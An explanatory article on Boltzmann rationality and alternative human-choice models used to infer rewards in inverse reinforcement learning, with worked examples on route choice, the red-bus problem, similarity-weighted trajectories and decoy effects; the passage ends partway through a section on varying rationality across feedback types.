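# Boltzmann rationality and other models of human choice in reward inference

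## How is a reward inferred from what a person does?

Reward inference is the estimation of what a person wants from what that person does. Engineers use it when a goal is hard to write down. Few people could list everything that makes a good taxi route or a well-cleared table, but many can demonstrate the task while a machine records them. The estimate takes the form of a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it. When the behaviour is a task of many steps, researchers call the problem inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), researchers in the largest published application fitted a reward function with 360 million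 parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

To infer a person's reward from their behaviour, an observer needs a *human model*, or likelihood, which gives the probability of each choice the person might make under each reward they might have. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for how particles spread over energy levels. It makes the probability of an option exponential in the option's value, so people mostly choose well, and large mistakes are rarer than small ones. This assumption about how people err can be false. Other models assume different patterns of error, so an observer can infer a different reward from the same behaviour depending on the model.

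### One corner, six mornings

A woman walking to work can turn into the park (A) or carry on along the high street (B). An observer has two hypotheses. Either she likes quiet, so A is worth 1 to her and B is worth 0, or she likes shops and the values are reversed. Over six mornings, she takes the park five times and the high street once.

The turn itself gives her no reward, since the pleasure comes in the ten minutes after it. What matters at the corner is therefore each action's *Q-value*, the total future reward expected from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Under the quiet hypothesis, A's Q-value is 1 and B's is 0. The observer's opinion before the first morning is the *prior*, say one half for each hypothesis. To get the *posterior*, the opinion after the sixth morning, the observer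 uses Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the six turns under that hypothesis and then rescaling the results to add up to one.

Without a model of how a person chooses, an observer has no likelihood to multiply the prior by. Five walks in the park could mean that a woman likes quiet, that she likes shops but has the map upside down, or that she doesn't care where she walks and is following a habit. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere makes any route optimal. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) use the term *planner* for the mapping from a person's reward function to their policy, errors included. The observer sees only the policy. A reward for shops, paired with a planner that gets everything backwards, produces the same walks as a reward for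 quiet paired with a sensible planner, so watching for six years instead of six days would not separate the two.

### From perfect choosers to noisy ones

The first algorithms assumed the simplest planner, a person who makes no mistakes. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), set out to extract a reward from "observed, optimal behavior". Even under this strong assumption, they found that many rewards would make the observed policy optimal. They proposed using linear programming to choose one that separates that policy as far as possible from its alternatives. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), also treated the expert as trying to maximise a reward, which they assumed was a weighted sum of known features.

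The assumption that she chooses perfectly cannot explain all six mornings. If she likes quiet, she never takes the high street, so Thursday's walk has probability zero, and if she likes shops, the other five walks have probability zero. Both hypotheses are ruled out, so an observer who applies Bayes' rule has to divide zero by zero.

Adding more hypotheses barely helps. Under perfect rationality, each choice imposes a hard constraint that the reward of the chosen option be at least as high as the reward of every alternative (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*). Her choices on five mornings require A to be worth at least as much as B, and her choice on Thursday requires the reverse. Both constraints hold only if she is indifferent between A and B, so one slip cancels the evidence from the other five mornings.

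Assuming that people act optimally also causes practical problems. In 2010 Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, made five flawed demonstrations of a simulated helicopter trying to hover by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller. They gave these to a method that looks for a cost function under which the demonstrator beats every alternative. No cost function made the flawed flights optimal, and the resulting controller flew badly. Their own noise-tolerant method produced a controller at least as good as the demonstrations. Economists had already found the same problem in human data, and Rawat and Rust describe it as statistical degeneracy. People in what looks like the same situation do different things, and a model with one best action per situation cannot explain why.

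The first IRL work to put a softmax likelihood in place of the infallible expert was, by Rawat and Rust's account, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). "Softmax" here means a rule that turns values into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Its general form is the Boltzmann formula:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

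Here s is the situation, R is the reward function, a is the action, and the sum runs over every action a′ open to the person. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the person favors better options. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β goes to infinity the person always picks the best option. Ramachandran and Amir write β as α and describe it as the observer's degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. Chan and colleagues call β the rationality constant. With two options, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to train language models from people's comparisons of pairs of answers.

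### What β does to the evidence

Under the quiet hypothesis, the person chooses the park on any one morning with probability exp(β)/(exp(β) + 1) and the high street with probability 1/(exp(β) + 1). Multiplying the probabilities of the six mornings' choices gives exp(5β)/(exp(β) + 1)⁶ for the whole record. Under the shops hypothesis, only Thursday's choice had the higher reward, so the record has probability exp(β)/(exp(β) + 1)⁶. The denominators cancel, and the odds in favour of the quiet hypothesis are exp(4β), where the 4 is the five park walks minus the one walk to the high street.

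| β | Chance of the park on one morning, if she likes quiet | Chance of the whole record, if she likes quiet | Odds for quiet over shops | Posterior for quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.016 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.023 | 2.2 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.056 | 55 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.006 | 485 million | above 0.99999999 |

So the same six walks can be weak evidence or close to proof, depending on the β the observer assumes. In the bottom row, where β = 5, the observer expects a quiet-lover to take the high street about once in 149 mornings, but has just seen it happen once in six. The quiet hypothesis fits the walks badly, but the shops hypothesis fits them far worse, and the posterior depends only on how the two compare. Setting β too high therefore makes the observer overconfident, and the calculation breaks down and exposes the mistake only when β is infinite.

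Ramachandran and Amir justify multiplying the mornings' probabilities together by further assuming that the expert follows a fixed policy, which does not change with what happened earlier, and is not exploring to learn about the surroundings. If a woman takes the high street on Thursday because three days of trees have bored her, she breaks the first condition, and the model treats her choice as noise. It does the same if she takes that street because she has just moved to the town and wants to see what is there, which breaks the second condition.

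Suppose the observer is a phone that will use its posterior to plan her route. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the plan with the smallest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the average reward, with each hypothesis weighted by its posterior probability. At β = 0.2, the average reward is 0.69 for the park and 0.31 for the high street, so the phone sends her through the park.

In 2007, they also tested the method on random simulated tasks with between 10 and 1,000 states. The demonstrators were a learning program that stopped short of the best policy and a planner that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither makes the kind of errors the Boltzmann model assumes, but the inferred rewards were still closer to the truth than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, which doesn't allow for errors.

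### β and the scale of the reward

β never appears in the formula without a value beside it, and this has an awkward consequence. If she likes quiet, the β that fits the record best is the one that puts the park's probability at exactly five in six. That is the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61. But the value gap of 1 between A and B was an arbitrary choice. A gap of 10 with β = 0.161 gives exactly the same probabilities, and so does a gap of 0.1 with β = 16.1. Her choices pin down the product of β and the gap. They cannot tell an observer whether she cares a great deal and chooses carelessly or cares a little and chooses with care. Adding the same amount to both values changes nothing either, because only differences between Q-values affect the odds.

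An observer has to fix either β or the scale of the rewards by assumption. Ziebart and colleagues left β out of their 2008 model and let the size of the rewards set the amount of noise, and the 2010 paper does the same. Ramachandran and Amir kept β. To prove that their sampling algorithm runs fast, they restrict rewards to a tiny range that shrinks as the number of states grows. They argue that this is no real restriction because multiplying every reward by a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but with β fixed, shrinking the rewards changes the likelihood. The expert in a large task is then modeled as choosing almost at random, and raising β to compensate would undo the bound on running time.

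Noise can also make choices more informative. A perfect chooser who prefers the park goes there every day, whether her preference is mild or strong. A noisy chooser goes more often the more she prefers it, so an observer who knows β can infer the strength of her preference from how often she goes. Chan and colleagues prove that Boltzmann behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative about the reward than perfect behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows what remains ambiguous about the reward in each case. Even with a Boltzmann-rational policy and a known β, there are some rewards that no data can separate.

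This inference depends on the person's mistakes following the Boltzmann model, and a good fit is no evidence that they do. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that any policy that gives every action some probability is the softmax of some Q-function, and that any Q-function corresponds to some reward. Suppose the woman actually likes shops, but takes the park five mornings in six because she has misread the map. The Boltzmann model fits her choices perfectly, with a reward that favours the park, so the fit doesn't reveal the error. The perfect-rationality model was also wrong, but its failure to fit the six mornings was visible.

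### Three models under one name

Each walk so far involved a single choice. In a task with several steps, the phrase "exponential in value" is ambiguous, because researchers have used at least three kinds of value that are easy to confuse.

Ramachandran and Amir use optimal Q-values. The person may make a mistake at this corner, but the value of each turn assumes she will choose perfectly at every later one. For example, a turn that earns nothing in itself but leads to a second fork with options worth 1 and 0 is worth 1, the value of the better option. This is a strange assumption about error, because the person may make a mistake at any corner but never expects to make one later.

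Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum entropy IRL in 2008, and it applies the exponential to the whole route at once:

P(route | R) ∝ exp(total reward along the route)

The argument for the whole-route model uses an example with three equally good routes between two places. Two of the routes share their first stretch and then divide, while the third is separate throughout. The whole-route model gives each route a probability of one third. Under the corner-by-corner model with optimal Q-values, the driver splits evenly at the first junction and again where the shared stretch divides, so the separate route gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. On the way back, the driver meets the junctions in a different order, so the percentages change even though the roads are the same. A route can therefore look unpopular merely because it has more junctions, and an observer who takes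 that at face value will infer that drivers dislike something about it.

Which split is right depends on how drivers decide. The whole-route model fits someone who settles the whole route before leaving home, and the corner-by-corner model may well fit someone who decides at each junction. Ziebart and colleagues compared the two using GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. On 7,403 test trips, the most likely route under their whole-route model overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8 per cent of the distance, against 77.3 per cent for the corner-by-corner model. The gap in probability was wider, since on a typical trip their model gave the actual route nearly three times the probability that the corner-by-corner model did. The result dates from 2008 and covers only taxi drivers in one city, but it suggests that experienced drivers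 think further ahead than the next junction.

Maximum causal entropy IRL, from the 2010 paper, goes back to choosing one action at a time but changes the values. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its *soft* Q-value, and two equations define that value together:

Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + expected V_soft(next situation)

V_soft(s) = log Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a))

The second line puts a log-sum-exp where an ordinary planner would take the maximum. (Confusingly, the 2010 paper uses "softmax" for this log-sum-exp, not for the choice probabilities.) The turn that leads to options worth 1 and 0 now has a value of log(e + 1), or about 1.31, which is more than the value of the better option. The extra 0.31 comes from having a choice. In the example of the three routes, the shared stretch gains log 2 in value because it later divides in two. That makes it twice as likely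 to be chosen as the separate route at the first junction, so each route has a probability of one third, as in the whole-route model.

Maximum causal entropy models value having a choice between two routes above the better route alone. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a demonstrator who receives a bonus for acting randomly. This is mathematically convenient, but Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people should care about randomness for its own sake. They give the economists' interpretation of the same equations, in which a woman choosing her route each morning has private reasons that the observer cannot see, such as rain or a letter to post. Having a choice lets her act on those reasons, so it is worth more to her than either route alone. Under this interpretation, taking a route that looks worse to the observer is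 not a mistake. The formula is the same under both interpretations, so using it does not commit the observer to a view on whether the person makes mistakes.

Chan and colleagues use another variant, in which the value of a fork is the average value of its options, weighted by how likely the person is to take each. This makes the turn in the example worth 0.73 at β = 1, because their simulated person expects to make mistakes later and values the turn less as a result. Three papers can therefore all describe a human as "Boltzmann-rational" but assign the same turn a value of 0.73, 1 or 1.31.

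### When outcomes are random

The whole-route model suits a road network because each turn always leads to the same road. The model goes wrong when chance decides part of the outcome, even in a simple gamble.

A person can take a sure reward of 1 or toss a fair coin that gives a reward of 3 or −3, which averages 0. With β = 1, the optimal and soft Q-value versions both give a 1/(1 + e), or 0.27, chance of gambling. They agree because no choice follows the toss. The whole-route model, in the form that Ziebart and colleagues use for random outcomes, weights each path by its probability times the exponential of its reward. The two gambling paths have a combined weight of 0.5 × exp(3) + 0.5 × exp(−3), about 10.07, and the sure reward has a weight of exp(1), about 2.72. The chance of gambling is therefore 10.07/(10.07 + 2.72), or 0.79.

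If the loss is −100 instead of −3, the Q-value versions put the chance of gambling at almost zero. The whole-route figure is still 0.79, because the exponentials of −3 and −100 are both close to zero. Gleave and Toyer explain that the model treats a lucky outcome as something the person can choose in exchange for a penalty, even though the person can't control the coin. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the outcome's probability, which for a fair coin is log 2, about 0.69.

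In reward inference, the whole-route model leads to the opposite error, undervaluing the prize. Suppose the person chooses by expected value and so gambles 27 per cent of the time. An observer using the whole-route model knows that the sure thing is worth 1 and the loss −3, and tries to infer the value of the prize. To lower the predicted rate of gambling from 79 per cent to the observed 27, the observer has to reduce the prize's value from 3 to about 0.67. The observer then wrongly concludes that the person prefers the sure thing to the prize. A machine that could give the person either one would therefore choose the sure thing, because it mistook ordinary caution about a coin toss for a low valuation of the prize.

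Ziebart and colleagues acknowledged in 2008 that their formula for random outcomes was an approximation that assumes randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. The exact version is better but still flawed. It averages over the ways the coin might land and, for each one, lets the person choose as if they already knew the result, which gives a 0.45 chance of gambling. The 2010 paper traces the flaw to this step, because outcomes that have not happened yet cannot influence earlier choices. Maximum causal entropy lets each choice depend only on what the person could know when making it, which brings the chance of gambling back to 0.27.

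When each action has only one possible outcome, the 2008 and 2010 models give identical probabilities, so the simpler whole-route formula is safe to use. It also works better on large problems, because a program can use it without a model of how the world responds to each action. Guided Cost Learning, one of the methods that extended IRL from small grids to simulated robot control, uses the whole-route formula for that reason. However, Gleave and Toyer warn that the formula is well founded only when outcomes don't depend on chance.

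## Why would choice probability be exponential in value?

Any curve that rises with value, exponential or not, would favour quiet over shops given the six mornings at the corner. The choice of curve matters because it sets how much rarer a large mistake is than a small one, and so how much an observer should infer from each. Researchers have reached the exponential from at least four starting points, and β means something different in each.

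### Odds that multiply

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds between two options should not depend on which other options are available, a condition called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). If a woman takes the route through the park five times as often as the one along the high street, she should keep to that ratio after the council opens a towpath as a third route, even though she now uses both less.

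IIA implies that each option has a weight and that people choose options in proportion to their weights, but it does not require the weights to be exponential in value. IIA would also hold if the weights were the values themselves, so that options worth 2 and 1 had odds of 2 to 1. But adding 10 to both values would then change the odds to 12 to 11, even though the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) therefore uses a stronger version of IIA, in which the odds depend only on the difference between the two values.

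Write ψ(d) for the odds of choosing an option over another that is worth d less. Let a be worth d1 more than b, and b be worth d2 more than c. The odds of a over b, times the odds of b over c, equal the odds of a over c. Since a is worth d1 + d2 more than c,

ψ(d1) · ψ(d2) = ψ(d1 + d2)

If one unit of value triples the odds, two units must multiply them by nine. The only increasing functions that behave this way are exponentials, so ψ(d) = exp(βd), where β is the logarithm of the factor by which one unit of value multiplies the odds, about 1.10 if the odds triple. This argument describes a regularity in people's errors without explaining why they make them.

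The argument also needs at least three options. With only two, as Pitis points out, any increasing function of the value difference satisfies IIA, because there is no other option that could affect the odds between them. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that for binary choices the classical derivation rests on a separate assumption, Luce's product rule, which requires the odds from separate pairwise choices to multiply in the same way. Developers of language models mostly ask people to compare two answers at a time, so IIA gives them no reason to prefer the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model to any other increasing curve.

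The logistic curve and a curve based on the normal distribution differ most clearly in their predictions about rare mistakes. Suppose a person prefers a to b 95 per cent of the time, and b to c 95 per cent of the time. Both curves can fit these figures, but the logistic curve puts the chance of choosing c over a at 1 in 362, and the normal curve puts it at about 1 in 2,000. If the two starting figures are 75 per cent, the curves give 10 and 9 per cent, so close comparisons hardly distinguish them. Both curves also assume that equal gaps in value are equally easy to judge. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) drops that assumption and lets the odds depend on how dissimilar the two options are as well as on their values.

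### Noise the observer cannot see

Economists read the formula as describing a person who has private reasons and makes no mistakes, and they call this the random utility model. Each option has a value q that the observer can model, plus a private term ε, and the person takes the option with the highest total. Daniel McFadden developed the model into a standard tool for predicting choices such as how people travel to work.

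Choice probabilities are exponential in value if the private terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that approximates the largest of many random draws. If the spread of the private terms is proportional to 1/β, then exp(−β(q + ε)) has the same distribution as the waiting time for an alarm that rings at random at an average rate of exp(βq). A higher total q + ε means a shorter wait, so the option with the highest total is the one whose alarm rings first. If one alarm rings 2.7 times an hour on average and another rings once an hour, the faster one has a 2.7/3.7 chance of ringing first, or about 73%. In general, an alarm's chance of ringing first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the Boltzmann formula.

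In this derivation, a higher β means the observer is missing less, since the standard deviation of the private term is about 1.28/β. If rain is one of the woman's private reasons and the observer starts measuring it, less of her behaviour looks random and the fitted β goes up, although she chooses exactly as before.

Other kinds of noise break IIA, as an example from Pitis shows. Option a is worth 2 or 5 with equal chance, b is worth 0 or 4, and c is always worth 3. With only a and b available, a is better in three of the four equally likely cases, so the odds are 3 to 1. When c is added, it is the best option in the case where a is worth 2 and b is worth 0. That leaves a best in two cases and b still best in one, so the odds fall to 2 to 1. John Yellott proved in 1977 that only Gumbel noise keeps the odds fixed when there are three or more options and the noise is independent and from a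 single distribution.

In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Matějka and McKay found no clear economic or psychological justification for assuming that people's private reasons follow a Gumbel distribution. One possible justification, which Pitis mentions, is that repeatedly taking the best of several noisy estimates may leave errors that are roughly Gumbel. Nobody has yet made that argument exact for decisions with many steps.

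### Good enough on average

In the appendix to their 2020 paper, Jeon, Milli and Dragan give a derivation that needs no theory of noise. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, settling for an option that is good enough. They assume that the person's average reward falls short of the best possible by a fixed amount. Many probability distributions over the options have this same shortfall. To assume nothing beyond the average, the observer picks the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how evenly the probability is spread.

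To maximise entropy while holding the average reward Σ p·r fixed, the observer adds β times the average reward to the entropy and finds the p at which small changes leave the sum unchanged. There, log p equals β·r plus a constant, so p is proportional to exp(β·r). The value of β depends on how far the average reward falls short of the maximum. It is infinite for a perfect chooser and negative for someone who does worse than random choice.

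A person choosing among options worth 0, 1 and 2 can average 1.5 in different ways. They might split their choices evenly between the best two, or take the best option three times in four and the worst the rest of the time. The maximum-entropy distribution with that average gives the options probabilities of 12, 27 and 62 per cent (rounded), with β = 0.83. With only two options of different value, the average alone determines the probabilities. For example, a woman choosing between a park worth 1 and a high street worth 0 can average 5/6 only by taking the park five times in six.

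Jeon and colleagues go too far in concluding that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent. Simon's satisficer rejects any option below a threshold, whereas the Boltzmann chooser takes the worst of the three options 12 per cent of the time and satisfies a threshold only on average. The derivation shows what an observer should assume if they know only the average shortfall. In reward inference they rarely know even that, because measuring it requires knowing the reward.

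### Paying for information

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) start from the cost of thinking. For example, an antelope that tried to consider every escape route would be eaten before it finished. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on the result's prior probability p, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Since the probabilities of successive steps multiply, the cost has to be a logarithm, −(1/β) log p.

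A person begins with default probabilities p₀, which describe what they would do without thinking, and pays to move to better ones. The best trade-off maximises

Σ p(a) · U(a) − (1/β) · Σ p(a) · log(p(a)/p₀(a))

where U(a) is the reward from option a. The solution is p(a) ∝ p₀(a) · exp(β · U(a)). Here β is an exchange rate, since a unit of information costs 1/β units of reward. At β = 0 thinking is unaffordable and the person acts on the default.

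The default can greatly change the inferred reward. Suppose that without thinking the woman would take the high street nine mornings in ten, because she used to work there. If she now takes the park five times in six, thinking has raised the odds of her taking the park from 1:9 to 5:1, a factor of 45, so β times the value gap is ln 45, or 3.81. An observer who ignores the old habit gets ln 5, or 1.61, and infers less than half of her preference for the park.

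Matějka and McKay explain where such a default could come from. Their decision maker does not know what the options are worth and can find out, but loses λ units of value for each unit of uncertainty removed. They show that this loss is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions asked. The best strategy leads to the same formula, with 1/λ in place of β, and also determines the default weights. Each option's weight is the probability of choosing it, averaged over all the situations the person thinks possible. If all the options look alike beforehand, the weights are equal and the formula reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann one. Otherwise, mistakes tend to favour options that looked good beforehand, and this bias grows as λ rises.

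| Starting point | What β measures | What would raise β |
|---|---|---|
| Luce's axiom | Log of the factor by which a unit of value multiplies the odds | The axiom gives no cause |
| Gumbel noise | How narrow the spread of private reasons is | The observer learns some of those reasons |
| Maximum entropy | How little reward the person loses on average | The person chooses better |
| Costly information | How much information a unit of reward buys | Finding out becomes cheaper |

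An observer can't tell from a fitted β which of these explanations is true, and the difference matters when the observer uses that β in a new setting. If the woman gets a better map, β should rise under the costly-information explanation. Under the Gumbel explanation it need not change, because she already knew what she wanted and how to get it.

### Axioms for a machine that chooses

In July 2026 Pitis published a derivation that covers values as well as choices. It bears on the soft values of maximum causal entropy, under which a choice between options worth 1 and 0 is worth 1.31 at β = 1. Standard expected utility theory rules that out, because a random mixture of outcomes should be worth their weighted average, here 0.73. Pitis applies the averaging rule only to external chance events, such as a coin toss, and uses separate axioms for the agent's own choices.

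At those points, IIA and the condition that better actions are more likely together give the softmax policy by Luce's argument. The value comes from a new axiom, Value IIA, which requires an action's probability to depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action became unavailable. At the fork, the agent would lose 1.31 without the better option and 0.31 without the worse one. The resulting rule, probability = 1 − exp(−β × loss), gives 0.73 and 0.27, which are the softmax probabilities. The axioms also imply that the fork's value equals the average reward plus an entropy bonus of 1/β times the entropy, or 0.73 + 0.58.

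The averaged values that Chan and colleagues use violate Value IIA. If a fork's value is the average of its options' values, removing one of two equally good options doesn't change the fork's value, and neither does removing one of ten. But the probability of choosing the removed option was a half in the first case and a tenth in the second.

Pitis calls Value IIA "a strong assumption" and also assumes that having a choice is valuable. The axioms are rules for how an agent should choose, whereas Luce was trying to model people. An engineer could use them to justify building a softmax agent, for example because adding an action later would not change the odds between the existing ones, but they are not evidence that the woman at the corner is such an agent. Pitis treats the agreement between several independent derivations as a sign that the Boltzmann form is important, but notes that it fails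 when options resemble one another.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's axiom in 1960, and economists now illustrate it with buses. A commuter likes the car and the red bus equally and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in its paint. IIA keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1, and the commuter likes the blue bus just as much, so the prediction is that he takes each a third of the time. Yet a commuter who doesn't care about paint would presumably still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

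The two buses violate the random utility model's assumption that the random terms in each option's utility are independent. Any private reason that makes the red bus attractive this morning, such as a book to finish, applies to the blue bus too, but the model draws a separate random term for each.

The same mistake distorts inferred rewards. Suppose half of real commuters drive and a quarter take each bus, and an observer fits the Boltzmann model to all three options. The car is twice as popular as either bus, so exp(β × gap) = 2, and the observer concludes that the car is worth ln 2/β more than a bus, when the true gap is zero. The error is 0.69 at β = 1 and 3.5 at β = 0.2. With ten identical buses, the error would be ln 10/β. If the company later withdraws the blue bus, the observer will predict that two thirds of trips are by car, when the real figure is still half.

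The usual fix is the nested logit model, which puts the buses in a group. The commuter chooses between the car and the group, then picks a bus within it. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, derives the car's share as 1/(1 + 2^(μ/μ_b)), where μ corresponds to β in the choice between car and bus, and μ_b corresponds to β in the choice between buses. The share is 1/3, as before, if the two are equal, and approaches 1/2 as μ/μ_b approaches zero. The model works if the observer knows which options belong together, which is easy with buses but much harder with routes through a city.

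Matějka and McKay get the intuitive answer without grouping the options. In their model, a person who knows beforehand that two options always have the same value treats them as one. To study partial resemblance, they consider a train worth 1/2 for certain and two buses that are each equally likely to be fast, worth 1, or slow, worth 0. If the buses are always fast or slow together, the person takes a bus half the time. If one is always fast when the other is slow, the person puts all their effort into finding out which is fast and never takes the train. Resemblance in this model depends on what the person believes, so an observer would have to know those beliefs to use it.

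A language model can face the same problem with many more near-duplicate options. Pitis imagines one choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann policy gives the ten paraphrases together 91 per cent of the probability and the one distinct response 9 per cent.

Near-duplicate answers can also distort rewards learned only from pairwise comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) relates Bradley–Terry reward learning to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many rivals it beats. If people's comparisons don't follow the Bradley–Terry curve exactly, an answer's fitted reward depends on which other answers it was compared with, and ten copies of an answer that it easily beats count as ten wins. Reweighting the training loss makes the method robust to near-duplicates, provided that people's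 preferences change smoothly between similar answers.

### Similar trajectories in robotics

A robot arm can reach a cup by infinitely many paths, most of them close to many others, so nearly every option has duplicates. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a human model for this case. It weights each trajectory ξ by the exponential of its reward, as usual, and then divides by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

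p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(φ(ξ))) / ∫ s(φ(ξ), ξ′) dξ′

Here φ(ξ) lists the trajectory's features, such as its distance from a table, and s measures how similar another trajectory ξ′ is to ξ. Similarity is highest when the features are identical and falls off along a bell curve with a width fitted to a sample of trajectories. If one path goes left around an obstacle and three equally good, near-identical paths go right, each right-hand path gets a third of its usual weight. The left path therefore keeps its probability of one half, compared with a quarter under the Boltzmann model.

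They tested this on 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. One group chose between a left and a right path around an obstacle, and 47.5 per cent went left. Another group saw the same left path with three similar paths on the right. Using the first group's odds, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23 per cent of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5 per cent. The actual figure was 41 per cent, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one. However, with only 37 people in the second group, the test could easily have missed a moderate error in LESS. Taken at face value, people behaved as if the three paths on the right counted as about 1.3 options. They also favoured one of those three paths, which neither model predicted.

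Under the Boltzmann model, how strongly a demonstration counts as evidence about the reward depends on how many similar alternatives it has. When there are many, the denominator contains many high-reward alternatives, so the robot learns too little from the demonstration, but when there are few, it learns too much. In simulations, Bobu and colleagues found that each model inferred the reward better when that same model had generated the demonstrations. LESS is therefore an improvement only to the extent that people choose as it assumes.

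They then asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm carrying a coffee mug. In separate tasks, people had to keep the arm close to a table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. A computer cannot list every path the arm could take, so it compares the demonstration with a random sample of paths. The researchers repeated the inference with ten different samples of each size to see how much the result varied. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results from a single demonstration with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but the models did not differ with 300 or 1,000. The table task showed a similar trend, while the body task showed a difference only at 1,000.

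Pooling all 12 people's demonstrations reversed the result, and the Boltzmann model was steadier. The paper's explanation is that a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominate the pooled Boltzmann inference, so it keeps arriving at the same answer. The experiment cannot show whether that answer is right, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

### Decoys

An extra option can also change the odds for reasons other than similarity. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson with cameras of low, medium and high price and quality. People who saw only the low and medium cameras chose each about equally often. Among people who saw all three, about half chose the medium one and about a quarter chose each of the others. An observer using the Boltzmann model would infer from the first group that the low and medium cameras are worth the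 same, and from the second that the medium one is worth ln 2/β more.

The attraction effect is harder to explain. It occurs when the extra option is a decoy, clearly worse than one existing option but not clearly worse than the other. Huber, Payne and Puto showed that adding a decoy can raise the share of choices going to the option it resembles. According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, this violated regularity, a weaker condition than IIA under which a new option can never make an old one more popular. The Boltzmann model cannot reproduce the effect with any β or any fixed rewards, since an extra option only adds a positive term to the denominator. Changing the noise distribution doesn't help, because every random utility model obeys regularity.

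Researchers have reported the attraction effect in gambles, judgements of shapes and the foraging of slime mould. But *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* notes that later work has cast doubt on how robust it is when people choose consumer products, so an observer can't assume it will appear in every menu.

Matějka and McKay show that a rational chooser can break regularity too. Suppose a safe option is worth 1/2, and a risky one is very probably worthless, depending on a fact the person doesn't know. Checking isn't worth the effort, so the person always takes the safe option. If the person is also offered a bet with a large gain or loss that depends on the same fact, checking becomes worthwhile, and the person sometimes learns that the risky option is better and takes it. An obviously worse decoy gives no such reason to check, so the effort of getting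 information does not by itself explain the attraction effect.

LESS gets the direction of the attraction effect wrong. Suppose two options are equally good, and we add a decoy that has nearly the same features as one of them but is so much worse that almost nobody picks it. The crowding term halves the weight of the option similar to the decoy, so its predicted share falls from a half to a third, whereas in the attraction effect its share rises.

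## What if people are more reliable in some choices than in others?

An observer who uses a single fixed β assumes that a given gap in value produces the same rate of error no matter who is choosing, how hard the task is, whether the person is tired, or whether they are steering a robot or picking the better of two videos.

When reliability varies, fitting a single β to everyone leads to wrong estimates of value. Suppose half the people comparing two options have β = 3 and the other half choose at random. If the options differ in value by 1, 73 per cent of choices favour the better one, which fits a single β of 0.98. If the gap is 2, the share rises only to 75 per cent, because the half with β = 3 were already nearly always right. An observer who keeps β at 0.98 infers a gap of 1.12 instead of 2.

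### Different people

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives each person a separate β between −1 and 1 and estimates it together with the rewards, without using test questions with known answers. The algorithm alternates between estimating the rewards from the current β values and estimating the β values from the current rewards. People whose answers fit the rewards implied by everyone else's answers get a higher β. As with a single β, the researchers have to fix the scale of the rewards by assumption.

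The gain was small on real data. In one dataset, 4,091 people made about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older. The method put 79.2 per cent of pairs in the right order, against 79.0 per cent for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, but the dataset's creators had already removed people who failed easy test questions. The gap became large when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, who made up as much as 44 per cent of the workforce.

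### Different kinds of feedback

The same person may compare two routes carefully but steer clumsily. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) fits a separate β for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person chooses when to halt a robot. It treats all three as Boltzmann choices, each from a different set of options.

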